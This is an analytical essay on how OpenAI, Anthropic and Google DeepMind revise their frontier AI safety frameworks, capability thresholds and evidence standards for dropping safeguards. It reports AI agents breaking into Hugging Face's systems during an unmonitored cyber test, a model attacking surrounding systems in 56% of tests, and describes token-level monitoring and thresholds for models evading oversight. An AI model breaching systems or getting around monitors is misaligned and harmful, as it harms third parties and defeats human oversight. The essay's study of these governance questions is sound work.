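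A company can also name in advance the findings that would prompt a revision. When OpenAI accepts a risk under its governance framework, it records the foreseeable conditions that could undermine its reasons for doing so. It also gives examples of what might lead it to update its report on a model: further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections to other systems that raise the risk, and a serious incident. Naming these in advance makes it harder to dismiss an awkward result later as insignificant. The company also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This is reasonable for a single release, but repeated releases could leave the report on a widely used model out of date.

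Triggers based on findings miss risks that nobody is looking for. OpenAI's 2023 framework tried to address this by making "unknown unknowns" a risk category, but the 2025 version dropped it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI would now revise its framework only after an unknown risk had become known, whereas the category was meant to prepare for risks before anyone could identify them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the removal, arguing that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Both could be right, since OpenAI may have ignored a category it needed.

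When a model nears a threshold, the company has an obvious reason to check its framework, because it is about to rely on it. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. For AI self-improvement, it also expects that by the time a model reaches the High threshold, it will have made significant progress on the investments that the Critical threshold will require. It made no such statement about cybersecurity.

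This kind of trigger depends on predicting when a model will reach the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the 2025 text for hardly mentioning forecasting, whereas the 2023 text had suggested that OpenAI would predict when models were about to reach a threshold and prepare its safeguards. Without a forecast, a company may learn that a model has reached the threshold only when the test results arrive, leaving it days or weeks to write rules that it could have written over months.

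Some thresholds are also triggered too late. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical self-improvement requires AI to produce a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* calculated that at least three generations would pass before the company could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this definition the lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, so that it would not have to wait for the lagging one. An ability may also have no threshold for a model to approach, as has been the case with persuasion since 2025.

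### Safeguards, incidents and rivals

Upgrading safeguards can leave a framework out of date even if the risk has not changed. If a company adopts a stronger protection than its framework requires, it can later drop that protection without breaking any promise. Requiring upgrades to trigger a review of the framework's text would close this gap between practice and commitment, but it would not address weak safeguards that nobody is improving. For those, OpenAI separately promises that if it finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient. This promise requires a review of the safeguards, but not necessarily of the framework.

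Incidents expose failures that nobody thought to test for, and they are hard to dismiss. But an incident can prompt a revision only if the company notices it, and some harm may already have happened by then. If the incident is a true catastrophe, the revision comes too late. An incident can also lead a company to focus its revision on preventing the last failure instead of more likely ones.

A rival's conduct can also prompt a revision. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. Rivals can also supply better ideas. OpenAI's 2025 revision credited Meta with informing its criteria for choosing which risks to track and noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. A rival's accident may also reveal a fault that the whole industry shares. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed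 that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. Anthropic then said it had found evidence of similar breaches by its own models, Axios reported.

Rivals' caution seems to have less influence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that a week after OpenAI slowed work on Astra, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic may have been correct, because one company's pause is weak evidence about another company's models.

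### OpenAI's framework before the summer of 2026

At OpenAI, several of these triggers occurred within weeks of each other. Its first framework, from December 2023, covered forecasting as well as testing, according to AGORA, and set up a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, this first framework barred OpenAI from releasing a model while its risk remained High and from continuing to train one while its risk remained Critical.

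OpenAI gave four reasons for rewriting its framework in April 2025, and no single event set off the change. Models would soon be capable enough to need safeguards that take company-wide planning, more frequent releases required automated tests, more companies were building frontier models, and OpenAI had learned from a year of experience. It wrote that its models had until then been safe to deploy in the tracked areas because of their limitations. The company therefore revised the framework before a model's capabilities made it necessary, which is what a good trigger should achieve.

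The new version defined High capability as one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defined Critical capability as one that creates a route to such harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI described safeguards for High models in an appendix. For Critical models, it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. It also said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that level.

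This order of work was sensible, since High was closer. But it left OpenAI with a document to finish before a model reached Critical, and no set date for finishing it. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* had already raised concerns about how quickly a model could go from High to Critical in cybersecurity.

OpenAI had several occasions to finish the Preparedness Framework but left it unchanged each time. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, OpenAI set out the extra safeguards and tests it was preparing. In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk, with a focus on defensive cybersecurity. The first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity followed in February 2026. In May, the governance framework repeated the definition of Critical cyber capability almost word for word as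 its own top tier, again without specifying the safeguards for it.

### The summer of 2026

The first trigger that summer was an incident in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was putting them through a cybersecurity test. The agents ran on an unreleased model other than Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its released products had at the time, which it had not applied to its own testing, and concluded that they would have prevented the breach.

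OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code and then reviewed each workload separately. It also paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. The pause included some of Astra's training. OpenAI has described it as a response to the incident, though news coverage often presented it alongside the finding about Astra.

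OpenAI separately found that Astra might be Critical. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, explained that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, although work that already met the new security requirements continued.

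On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, naming both the incident and Astra as reasons for a broader approach. Axios reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that OpenAI denied its new safety measures were simply a reaction to the breach. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute, ongoing at the time of the announcement, over whether OpenAI had disbanded that team. OpenAI also disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outstripping progress on safety. That is also a trigger, but whether it has been met depends entirely on what the company's leaders feel.

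By then OpenAI had changed its monitoring considerably. Detectors now inspected the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) it produced and passed anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert was false. The company estimated that this monitoring took computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. That is a large commitment to make without a written rule requiring it, and it would be tempting to cut later.

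OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face incident on August 26, according to its *Security* news page, eight days after announcing the rewrite. On August 28, it restarted the large training run. On September 1, it designated Astra as Critical and declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release under the existing framework. OpenAI had also created a test based on the incident, using the hardest tasks from the original evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it could not solve the problem. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

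### Which parts of the text were not ready

The threshold was specific enough for OpenAI to act before it was sure that Astra met it, but the rules for what to do next were much less complete.

| Subject | April 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for Critical models | Left for later, with development to halt until OpenAI specified them | Set requirements in August and described them in announcements |
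| Next version of the framework | Expected before any model reached Critical | Announced a rewrite on August 18 and designated Astra under the old text |
| Models that act harmfully on their own | For High cyber models, safeguards required in large-scale internal deployment | Required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol |
| Uncertain test results | The advisory group finds the threshold crossed or not crossed, or asks for more research | Applied stricter rules as soon as it could not rule out Critical |

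The most serious gap was in the rule on halting development. OpenAI had to stop until it had "specified" adequate safeguards, but the framework did not state where or in how much detail. OpenAI arguably met this condition when it announced new security requirements along with the finding, in which case no halt was required. On a stricter reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until a new version of the framework set out the Critical standard. On a third reading, the rule did not apply until OpenAI confirmed the designation on September 1. Because the text allows all three readings, outsiders can't say with confidence whether OpenAI kept its promise.

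OpenAI wrote that it expected to revise the framework before reaching the Critical level, but it did not do so. This was not quite a promise, but it was the only trigger in the document tied to that level, and it had no owner, deadline or consequence. If OpenAI had required itself to publish a Critical standard within, say, three months of its first High model in cybersecurity, the standard would have been due in May 2026.

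In the Hugging Face incident, the evaluation itself was dangerous. This exposed a different weakness in OpenAI's framework, which treated evaluations mainly as a way to discover danger. OpenAI had required safeguards against a model rated High in cybersecurity acting on its own, but only for "large-scale internal deployment". A test run does not obviously count as one, although a test of hacking ability gives a model both a reason and the tools to attack something. None of the thresholds would have flagged the danger, because OpenAI had misjudged the model's ability.

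If OpenAI had written even a rough draft of the Critical standard in April 2025, outsiders could have compared the requirements of August 2026 with it and asked about anything that had become weaker. There is still a reasonable defense of leaving the standard open, because OpenAI would have written the draft without the lessons of the incident and would probably have needed to replace much of it.

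### Whether the new framework has appeared

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewritten Preparedness Framework, though it has published several related documents. One of these, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28), argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It gives some early guidelines and says OpenAI is working on a framework to codify these practices. It is unclear whether that framework will be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

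OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an October 29 update to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework between early October and November 9. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, explains how the company protects its models during research, internal use and public release. Outsiders can learn more about current practice from documents like these than from the April 2025 framework. But these documents don't replace the framework, because they describe what the company does now without committing it to continue.

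In the almost 16 weeks since OpenAI announced the rewrite, it has kept releasing models, including GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on November 5. If METR's faster doubling rate still holds, time horizons could have grown by nearly 80% over that period.

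## How capability thresholds are redefined

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's threshold for cybersecurity was clear enough to act on, but the rules for what to do next had gaps. Anthropic has had more trouble with a threshold itself, having defined or reworded the one for AI that automates AI research in five of the eight versions since its first framework. This threshold matters because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, leaving less time to prepare for each.

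### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

| Version | What would meet the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (Sep 2023) | Not in force. An early guess: a model whose weights would be a massive boost to a malicious AI program |
| 2.0 (Oct 2024) | A model that can do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or that can fit two years of scaling at the 2018–2024 average into one |
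| 2.1 (Mar 2025) | The same two abilities, as separate levels with different safeguards |
| 3.0 (Feb 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (Apr 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress at twice the pace expected without AI's help, plausibly because of automation |
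| 3.4 (Jul 2026) | The same replacement, or progress at twice the pace expected without AI's help and also twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much |

In 2023, Anthropic had a firm threshold only for a related ability, self-replication. A model that succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to reveal early signs of this ability needed the next level of safeguards. This was fairly easy to check, but in version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic concluded that models with these abilities did not need those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation.

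Version 2.0 also contained the first working threshold for AI research. Anthropic measured acceleration in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements that get more out of the same power. It estimated that computing power grew by a factor of 4.2 a year between 2018 and 2024, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35 times a year, or about 1,200 times (35²) over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

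That number is less exact than it looks. Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate, and squaring the total also squares any error in it. With a factor of 2, the threshold would fall to about 550. Version 3.1 illustrates the same idea with growth of 9 times a year, which puts the threshold at 81. This was only an example, but it shows how much the threshold depends on what counts as progress.

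In version 2.1, Anthropic split the threshold because its two halves, automating an entry-level job and dramatic acceleration, called for different safeguards. Both had previously required at least enough security to stop thieves without state backing from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic had said it expected to require more than this, especially for dramatic acceleration. After the split, dramatic acceleration required, at a minimum, security against states. Automating an entry-level job required the original minimum, along with a written case explaining how the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic described the split as a clarification. It made the requirements for the upper level firmer but dropped the expectation of stronger security for the lower one.

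Anthropic removed the lower level in version 3.0. Two weeks earlier, it had said that this level was becoming difficult to rule out confidently, although it judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached it. A model that could do a junior researcher's whole job without much changing the overall pace of research would have met the old threshold but not the new one.

Another threshold in the same version covers some of what the removed threshold covered. It applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily and gives access to sensitive assets, so that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects later. An AI system doing research inside Anthropic might well qualify. But this threshold depends on how the company uses a model as well as what the model can do, so it is not a direct replacement. Although Anthropic had just removed an earlier threshold,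 it also wrote that it might be sensible to add thresholds that were earlier or easier to measure.

### Two meanings of "double"

A simple model shows how far apart the two readings of version 3.0 are: doubling the pace of progress, which Anthropic settled on in version 3.1, and doubling the productivity of researchers. Suppose that progress depends equally on research labor (L) and computing power (C):

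pace of progress = L^0.5 × C^0.5

If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, the effect is the same as doubling L. The pace rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so a year brings about 17 months of progress rather than the 24 that a doubled pace would bring. To double the pace with the same computing power, AI would have to make researchers four times as productive.

The model is only an illustration, and the equal weights are an assumption. Other weights give different gaps:

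| Weight on research labor | Pace if productivity doubles | Productivity gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 2.7 times |

The choice of reading matters more when progress depends less on labor. If computing power is the main bottleneck, a company could make its researchers several times more productive and still be well short of the threshold. The model also leaves out complications, such as AI researchers using computing power that experiments need.

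Besides settling this, version 3.1 changed the threshold in two ways that Anthropic's website did not mention.

One change added full replacement of Anthropic's research staff as a separate way to meet the threshold. This tightens the threshold, because models might be able to replace all the staff even if a shortage of computing power kept progress from doubling.

The other was to change the baseline. Version 3.0 compared progress with the historical record from 2018 to 2024. Version 3.1 compared it with the pace Anthropic would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research, which the company has to estimate because nobody can observe it. The change could raise or lower the threshold. With the 2018–2024 average pace set at 1, if heavy spending on chips would have raised the pace to 1.5 without any help from AI, the actual pace would have to reach 3 to count as a doubling,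 rather than 2 as under version 3.0. If progress would have slowed to 0.5 without AI, a pace of 1 would be enough.

### The July 2026 revision

In July, Anthropic ruled out the second of these possibilities. It explained in the changelog that people had asked whether the threshold would apply if AI progress were steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI, and it answered that the threshold would not apply. It argued that if AI only made up for a slowdown from other causes, the trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold was meant to mark the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

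Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework required the actual pace to be at least twice the pace expected without AI's help. Version 3.4 requires it to be at least twice that expected pace or twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, whichever is larger. Anthropic measures the fastest sustained pace over at least three generations of models. Any pace that passes the new test would also have passed the old one, but a pace that passed the old test may fail the new one. Version 3.1 also required only that the trend "could" lead to still greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem likely.

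Judged by the text alone, the July edit loosened the threshold. Anthropic might reply that it never meant to include the case where AI only offsets a slowdown and keeps progress steady, and it deserves credit for describing that case openly. Its reasoning also makes sense for a threshold about speed. But the slowdown may be temporary. If a chip shortage was slowing progress and then ended, the pace could double within months without the models becoming more capable, and the company would reach the threshold with little time to prepare. Even before the shortage ended, AI would account for half of the company's progress, so extra caution seems warranted even if the pace is steady.

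The definition also affects when Anthropic must obtain an external review. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this threshold, and it must obtain a review when a risk report covers such a model and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. Raising the threshold therefore delays compulsory review, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review sooner.

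### The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could help create new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rewrote the threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". A threat model is an account of who might cause harm and how. Anthropic did not explain in the changelog what was wrong with the old wording, so readers have to compare the two texts themselves.

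| | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Substitutes for scarce human expertise |
| Whom it helps | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs |
| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |

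Under the new text, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists on the team, from designing the weapon to spreading it. This is harder to meet than the old standard of significant help. A model that made an expert team much faster but still left it needing the specialist could have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. But the new text also covers less destructive weapons, so a model that could replace the specialist on a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would now meet the threshold, which it would not have done before.

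The edit loosened one part of the threshold and tightened another. It probably also made the threshold easier to apply, since experts can easily disagree about whether help is significant but have at least some basis for judging whether a team still needs a particular kind of specialist. The change would have been much easier to assess if Anthropic had explained, in a sentence or two, why it had become less worried about models that only speed up experts.

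The new text usefully fixes the point of comparison by defining "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, the threshold could drift upward, because each new model would be compared with the previous one and would seem to add little. Anthropic's first framework dealt with a version of this problem by excluding other companies' language models from the baseline, so that a company could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to another company's.

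Coverage can change without appearing as an edit to a particular threshold. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, both weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Since version 3.0, they have covered only chemical and biological weapons.

### How Google DeepMind has revised its levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need. By version 2.0, in February 2025, its framework also included exploratory levels for instrumental reasoning, meant to give warning when a model might start to reason deceptively.

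Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. Both companies had access to much the same research, so the difference probably reflects their views on where such a risk should be handled. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says that research on it is at an early stage.

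Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that most needed rigorous governance. Sharpening a definition can mean clarifying it or narrowing it, and they did not list any abilities that no longer counted.

The next revision came in April 2026, without a press release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, changed the levels as follows:

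| Risk | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | One critical level | The same level, plus a tracked level |
| Cyberattacks | One critical level | The same |
| Harmful manipulation | One critical level, exploratory | The same |
| Automated AI research | Two critical levels | The same, merged with misalignment |
| Misalignment | Two illustrative levels | One tracked level |

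A tracked capability level is a threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind already had alert thresholds, which warn that a model may soon reach a critical level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, explains that a tracked level is instead a threshold in its own right. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and it can release the model only if it finds that risk acceptable. For a critical level, it must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

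The commentary welcomed tracked levels because they bring in safeguards before a risk becomes severe. Whether they work as an early warning depends on where Google DeepMind sets them. The tracked and critical levels for weapons use nearly the same words. The main difference is between "significant" and "severe" harm, which the framework does not explain in practical terms. A model may well become able to help with smaller attacks before larger ones, but the time between the two could be too short to be useful. Cyberattacks have no tracked level, although OpenAI ran short of time on cybersecurity a few months later.

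For misalignment, version 3.0 described a model with enough awareness of its situation, and enough ability to get around basic oversight, that Google DeepMind could not rule out its "significantly undermining human control". This was a critical level, the category for severe harm, but it was included only as an illustration and created no firm duties. Version 3.1 uses almost the same description for its Stealth and Situational Awareness tracked level, and requires the company to regularly assess the risk from such a model, including the risk from its use inside the company. The requirements are now stricter, although the new label suggests a smaller danger. The commentary called the description vague and raised the question of which tests would show that a model fits it.

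Version 3.0 also had a second illustrative level for models that could undermine human control even while people monitored their written reasoning. Google DeepMind has since removed that level, and the changelog mentions the merger of the two risk areas but not this removal. No safeguard was lost, because the old text listed only future research as the response. But the framework no longer marks the point at which monitoring a model's reasoning stops being enough, which seems important to watch for.

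In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind promised to update the document at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promises only to review it. Under version 3.0, if a model set off an alert while still quite far from the critical level, the company would add more tests. Under version 3.1, it may also reset the alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable. This lets the company correct alerts that go off too early, but Anthropic's first framework was much stricter about such corrections. If a test went off before the next safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training. If it then decided that the test had been too cautious, it had to write a new test and update the public document before training could resume.

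### Testing whether a new definition is looser

Companies tend to describe their redefinitions with words like "clarify", "refine" and "sharpen", which don't show whether a threshold has been raised or lowered. They could show this by applying the old and new definitions to the same models and publishing both results.

The company would start with its most capable models, including any still in training. It would use the same evidence to judge each model against the old and new versions of the threshold, and report whether the model met each version and what the company would then have to do. If a model met the old version but not the new one, the change loosened the threshold, at least for that model. The reverse result would show that the change tightened it.

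Real models won't always reveal a difference, since they may all be well below or well above both versions of the threshold. The company should therefore add a few hypothetical models close to the threshold. The following table does this for Anthropic's threshold on AI research. A pace of 1 is the 2018–2024 average, which for simplicity is also assumed to be the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Unless otherwise noted, the models help researchers but can't replace any of them.

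| Hypothetical model | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an entry-level researcher's whole job and raises the pace from 1 to 1.1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Doubles researchers' productivity and raises the pace from 1 to 1.4 | No | Only on the reading Anthropic rejected | No | No |
| Keeps the pace at 1 when it would have fallen to 0.5 | No | No | Arguably | No |
| Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at four times the cost, with a pace of 1.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
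| Raises the pace to 2.2 when spending alone would have raised it to 1.5 | Yes | Arguably | No | No |
| Raises the pace from 1 to 2.2, with more acceleration likely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Except in the second row, the results for version 3.0 use Anthropic's own reading of the text. The results suggest that the largest loosening came with version 3.0, which dropped the reference to an entry-level researcher. Version 3.1 is stricter than version 3.0 in some cases and looser in others. All the versions give the same result in the last row, where AI is clearly speeding up AI research, so the rewording matters mainly for models that fall short of that.

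Anthropic could easily have run this test on a real model in February 2026. It had just assessed Claude Opus 4.6 against the old threshold when it published the new one, and it could have reported the results for both side by side. It could publish such comparisons in its risk reports, which come out every three to six months and already have to discuss whether the company believes its models have crossed the relevant thresholds.

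When the psoriasis review switched to a new tool for judging bias, readers could see how much the ratings changed because of the tool alone.

The test has weaknesses. The company would normally apply both texts itself, and for AI research both results depend on its estimate of how fast progress would be without AI. It could bias that estimate or get it wrong. Where the old text was ambiguous, the company would need to report a result for each plausible reading, including any it never intended. The company could also choose hypothetical models that make a change look harmless, so it would help if outsiders could propose some.

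The test also can't show whether a change was a good idea. Anthropic's 2024 change to its self-replication threshold would have failed, since a model could meet the old threshold without needing stronger safeguards under the new text. If Anthropic was right that such models weren't dangerous enough to need those safeguards, loosening the rule was the correct decision. The test would only show that the rule had become looser, so that people could ask why.

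### When a threshold should change

Some of the first thresholds were vague, unmeasurable or aimed at the wrong ability, which is the case for redefining them. A vague threshold lets the company choose the convenient reading when a model gets close, so keeping it doesn't make a framework stricter. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic could have cited the text to justify waiting for the pace of progress to double, while an outsider could have cited the same text to argue that the company was late. Version 3.1 made it possible to hold the company to one meaning.

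A threshold can also be too low. If it forces a company to apply expensive safeguards to models that turn out to be harmless, staff may stop taking the framework seriously, and the company will have less time and money for dangerous models. Anthropic made a related argument in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, when it stopped using tests specified in advance. It said that such tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

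The argument against redefining a threshold once models get close to it is that the people rewording it have a good idea which wordings their latest model would meet. This matters even if they are honest, because there may be several reasonable ways to define automated AI research, and it is easy to be most persuaded by the one that lets work continue. WHO's panel on remdesivir limited a similar temptation by agreeing on its voting rule before it discussed the drug.

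Anthropic's record offers some support for this worry, but not proof. The company reworded its threshold for AI research three times between February and July 2026, while its models were improving quickly. It dropped the entry-level researcher standard two weeks after saying that this level was becoming hard to rule out. But version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that probably took much longer than two weeks to prepare, and the standard was flawed if the company could apply it only through subjective judgments. The option of replacing the whole research staff, added in April, could also bring the threshold into force sooner.

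Even when each change is reasonable, frequent redefinition also prevents people outside the company from comparing successive models against one fixed threshold. If a company reports in March that a model is below the threshold and in August that its successor is too, the two reports may refer to different thresholds, and the second may be true only because the definition changed in between. Publishing results under both the old and new definitions would keep the models comparable for at least one more round.

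Google DeepMind kept the wording of its critical levels for AI research the same from version 3.0 to version 3.1 of its framework, so outsiders can compare models across the two. But the wording is loose. One level applies when AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure for how much. The other applies when a model can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google's AI researchers at roughly comparable cost, which could mean one team or every team. Keeping the wording stable is less useful if the company can still decide what it means when a new model arrives.

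Some of these problems can be found before new models arrive. Readers found the two meanings of "double" just by reading version 3.0 carefully. In February, people could also have asked the question behind the July revision, about progress that stays steady only because of AI. Anthropic might have avoided at least one of the later revisions by publishing a draft with a few hypothetical models and asking readers which ones the draft covered.

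## How strong the evidence for a change must be

However well a company words a threshold, someone has to decide whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed it. People can easily confuse this with deciding whether the evidence justifies relaxing a safeguard. A company should act on much weaker evidence when adding protection than when removing it.

Some frameworks already require stronger safeguards unless the company can show they are unnecessary. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep a model on ordinary safeguards only if it could show that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. OpenAI applied stricter rules to Astra as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level.

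### Why removing a safeguard takes more evidence than adding one

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss to expect from a dangerous model without the safeguard, and c the cost of keeping the safeguard. Dropping the safeguard saves c but adds an expected loss of p × L. The company should therefore keep it as long as p × L is larger than c, which means as long as

p > c/L

Suppose a filter for dangerous biology requests costs $200 million a year in computing power, staff and lost customers, and a dangerous model without the filter would cause $100 billion in damage that year. The ratio of cost to damage, c/L, is then 0.2%, so the company should keep the filter unless it is more than 99.8% sure that the model is harmless.

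| Cost of the safeguard (c) | Loss without it (L) | Keep it while p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $100 billion | 0.2% |
| $2 billion | $100 billion | 2% |
| $200 million | $10 trillion | 0.002% |
| $200 million | $1 billion | 20% |

The same cutoff applies to adding a safeguard. But because the cutoff is so low, weak evidence of danger can push p above it, while it takes a lot of evidence of safety to bring p back down. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If a company initially puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 0.1% and the test flags the model, the probability rises to about 0.8%. That is four times the cutoff, so a single result from a mediocre test is enough to justify adding the filter.

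Suppose the company already has the filter, because it put the probability of danger at 20%. One clean result lowers this to 5.3%, a second to 1.2% and a third to 0.3%. Only a fourth brings it below the cutoff. This assumes that the four results are independent. If the testers used the same weak prompts every time, the last three tests add very little.

The last row of the table shows what happens when a company counts only its own losses. If it would pay for 1% of a $100 billion disaster, it would set L at $1 billion and drop the filter at a risk a hundred times higher than the public should accept. This could happen even if the people making the decision were honest about the evidence.

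### Whether any safeguard would ever come off

One objection is that companies that followed this argument would never remove a safeguard. If L is $10 trillion, a company has to be sure that the chance its model is harmful is below 1 in 50,000. Nobody can be that sure, since the chance of a serious mistake in the assessment is higher than that. Keeping old safeguards also has drawbacks, because filters block biologists' legitimate questions and the staff who maintain old safeguards can't work on new ones.

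A good safety record is weak evidence that catastrophes are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a catastrophe happens less than once in 500 years takes about 1,500 years without one. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that summer a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Even if nothing went wrong during the gap, that would hardly show that the classifiers were unnecessary, because eleven months without a catastrophe would be more than 99% likely even if the yearly chance of one were 1%.

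A safeguard's effectiveness can change too. If it prevents only a share e of the loss, the company should keep it while p is above c/(e × L). When e is 1%, the cutoff in the first example rises from 0.2% to 20%. A company could therefore justify dropping a filter for a dangerous model by showing that people easily get around it, or that they can get the same help from a model anyone can download. Testers can measure within weeks how easily people get around a filter. This argument is somewhat dangerous, because every company could use the others' carelessness as an excuse. It is safer as a reason to replace a weak safeguard with a better one.

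A company can also remove some safeguards in stages. It might lift a filter for a small group of verified scientists, watch what happens, and restore the filter if necessary. This keeps L small during the trial. Staged removal does not work for the security of a model's weights, because nobody can take back stolen weights.

The objection still holds for the largest losses, because no test can bring p below the cutoff. The only change the formula supports is a better or cheaper safeguard.

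### Looking at the same data many times

Companies test their models repeatedly, and each new look at the results is another chance for a random fluctuation to mislead them. At the commonly used 5% significance level, a single look produces a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real effect. If researchers look again whenever new data arrive, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 8% after two looks, 14% after five and 19% after ten. The chance would rise faster with separate experiments, to 23% after five and 40% after ten, because they would not reuse earlier data.

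In living reviews, statisticians correct for repeated looks at the evidence with sequential methods, which set a stricter standard for each look. If reviewers plan five looks, a significance level of about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. Another version starts very strict and relaxes later. At the first of five looks, a result counts only if chance alone would produce one that strong about five times in a million, and by the last look the standard is close to the usual 5%.

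To use this in a living review, reviewers estimate how many patients a single trial would need. If the estimate is 4,000 and the studies so far include 1,000, they apply the standard for a trial that is a quarter complete. Some statisticians don't think reviews need the correction. They point out that reviewers, unlike the people running a trial, cannot stop the research when a result looks good. These statisticians would rather judge how large and how certain the effect is.

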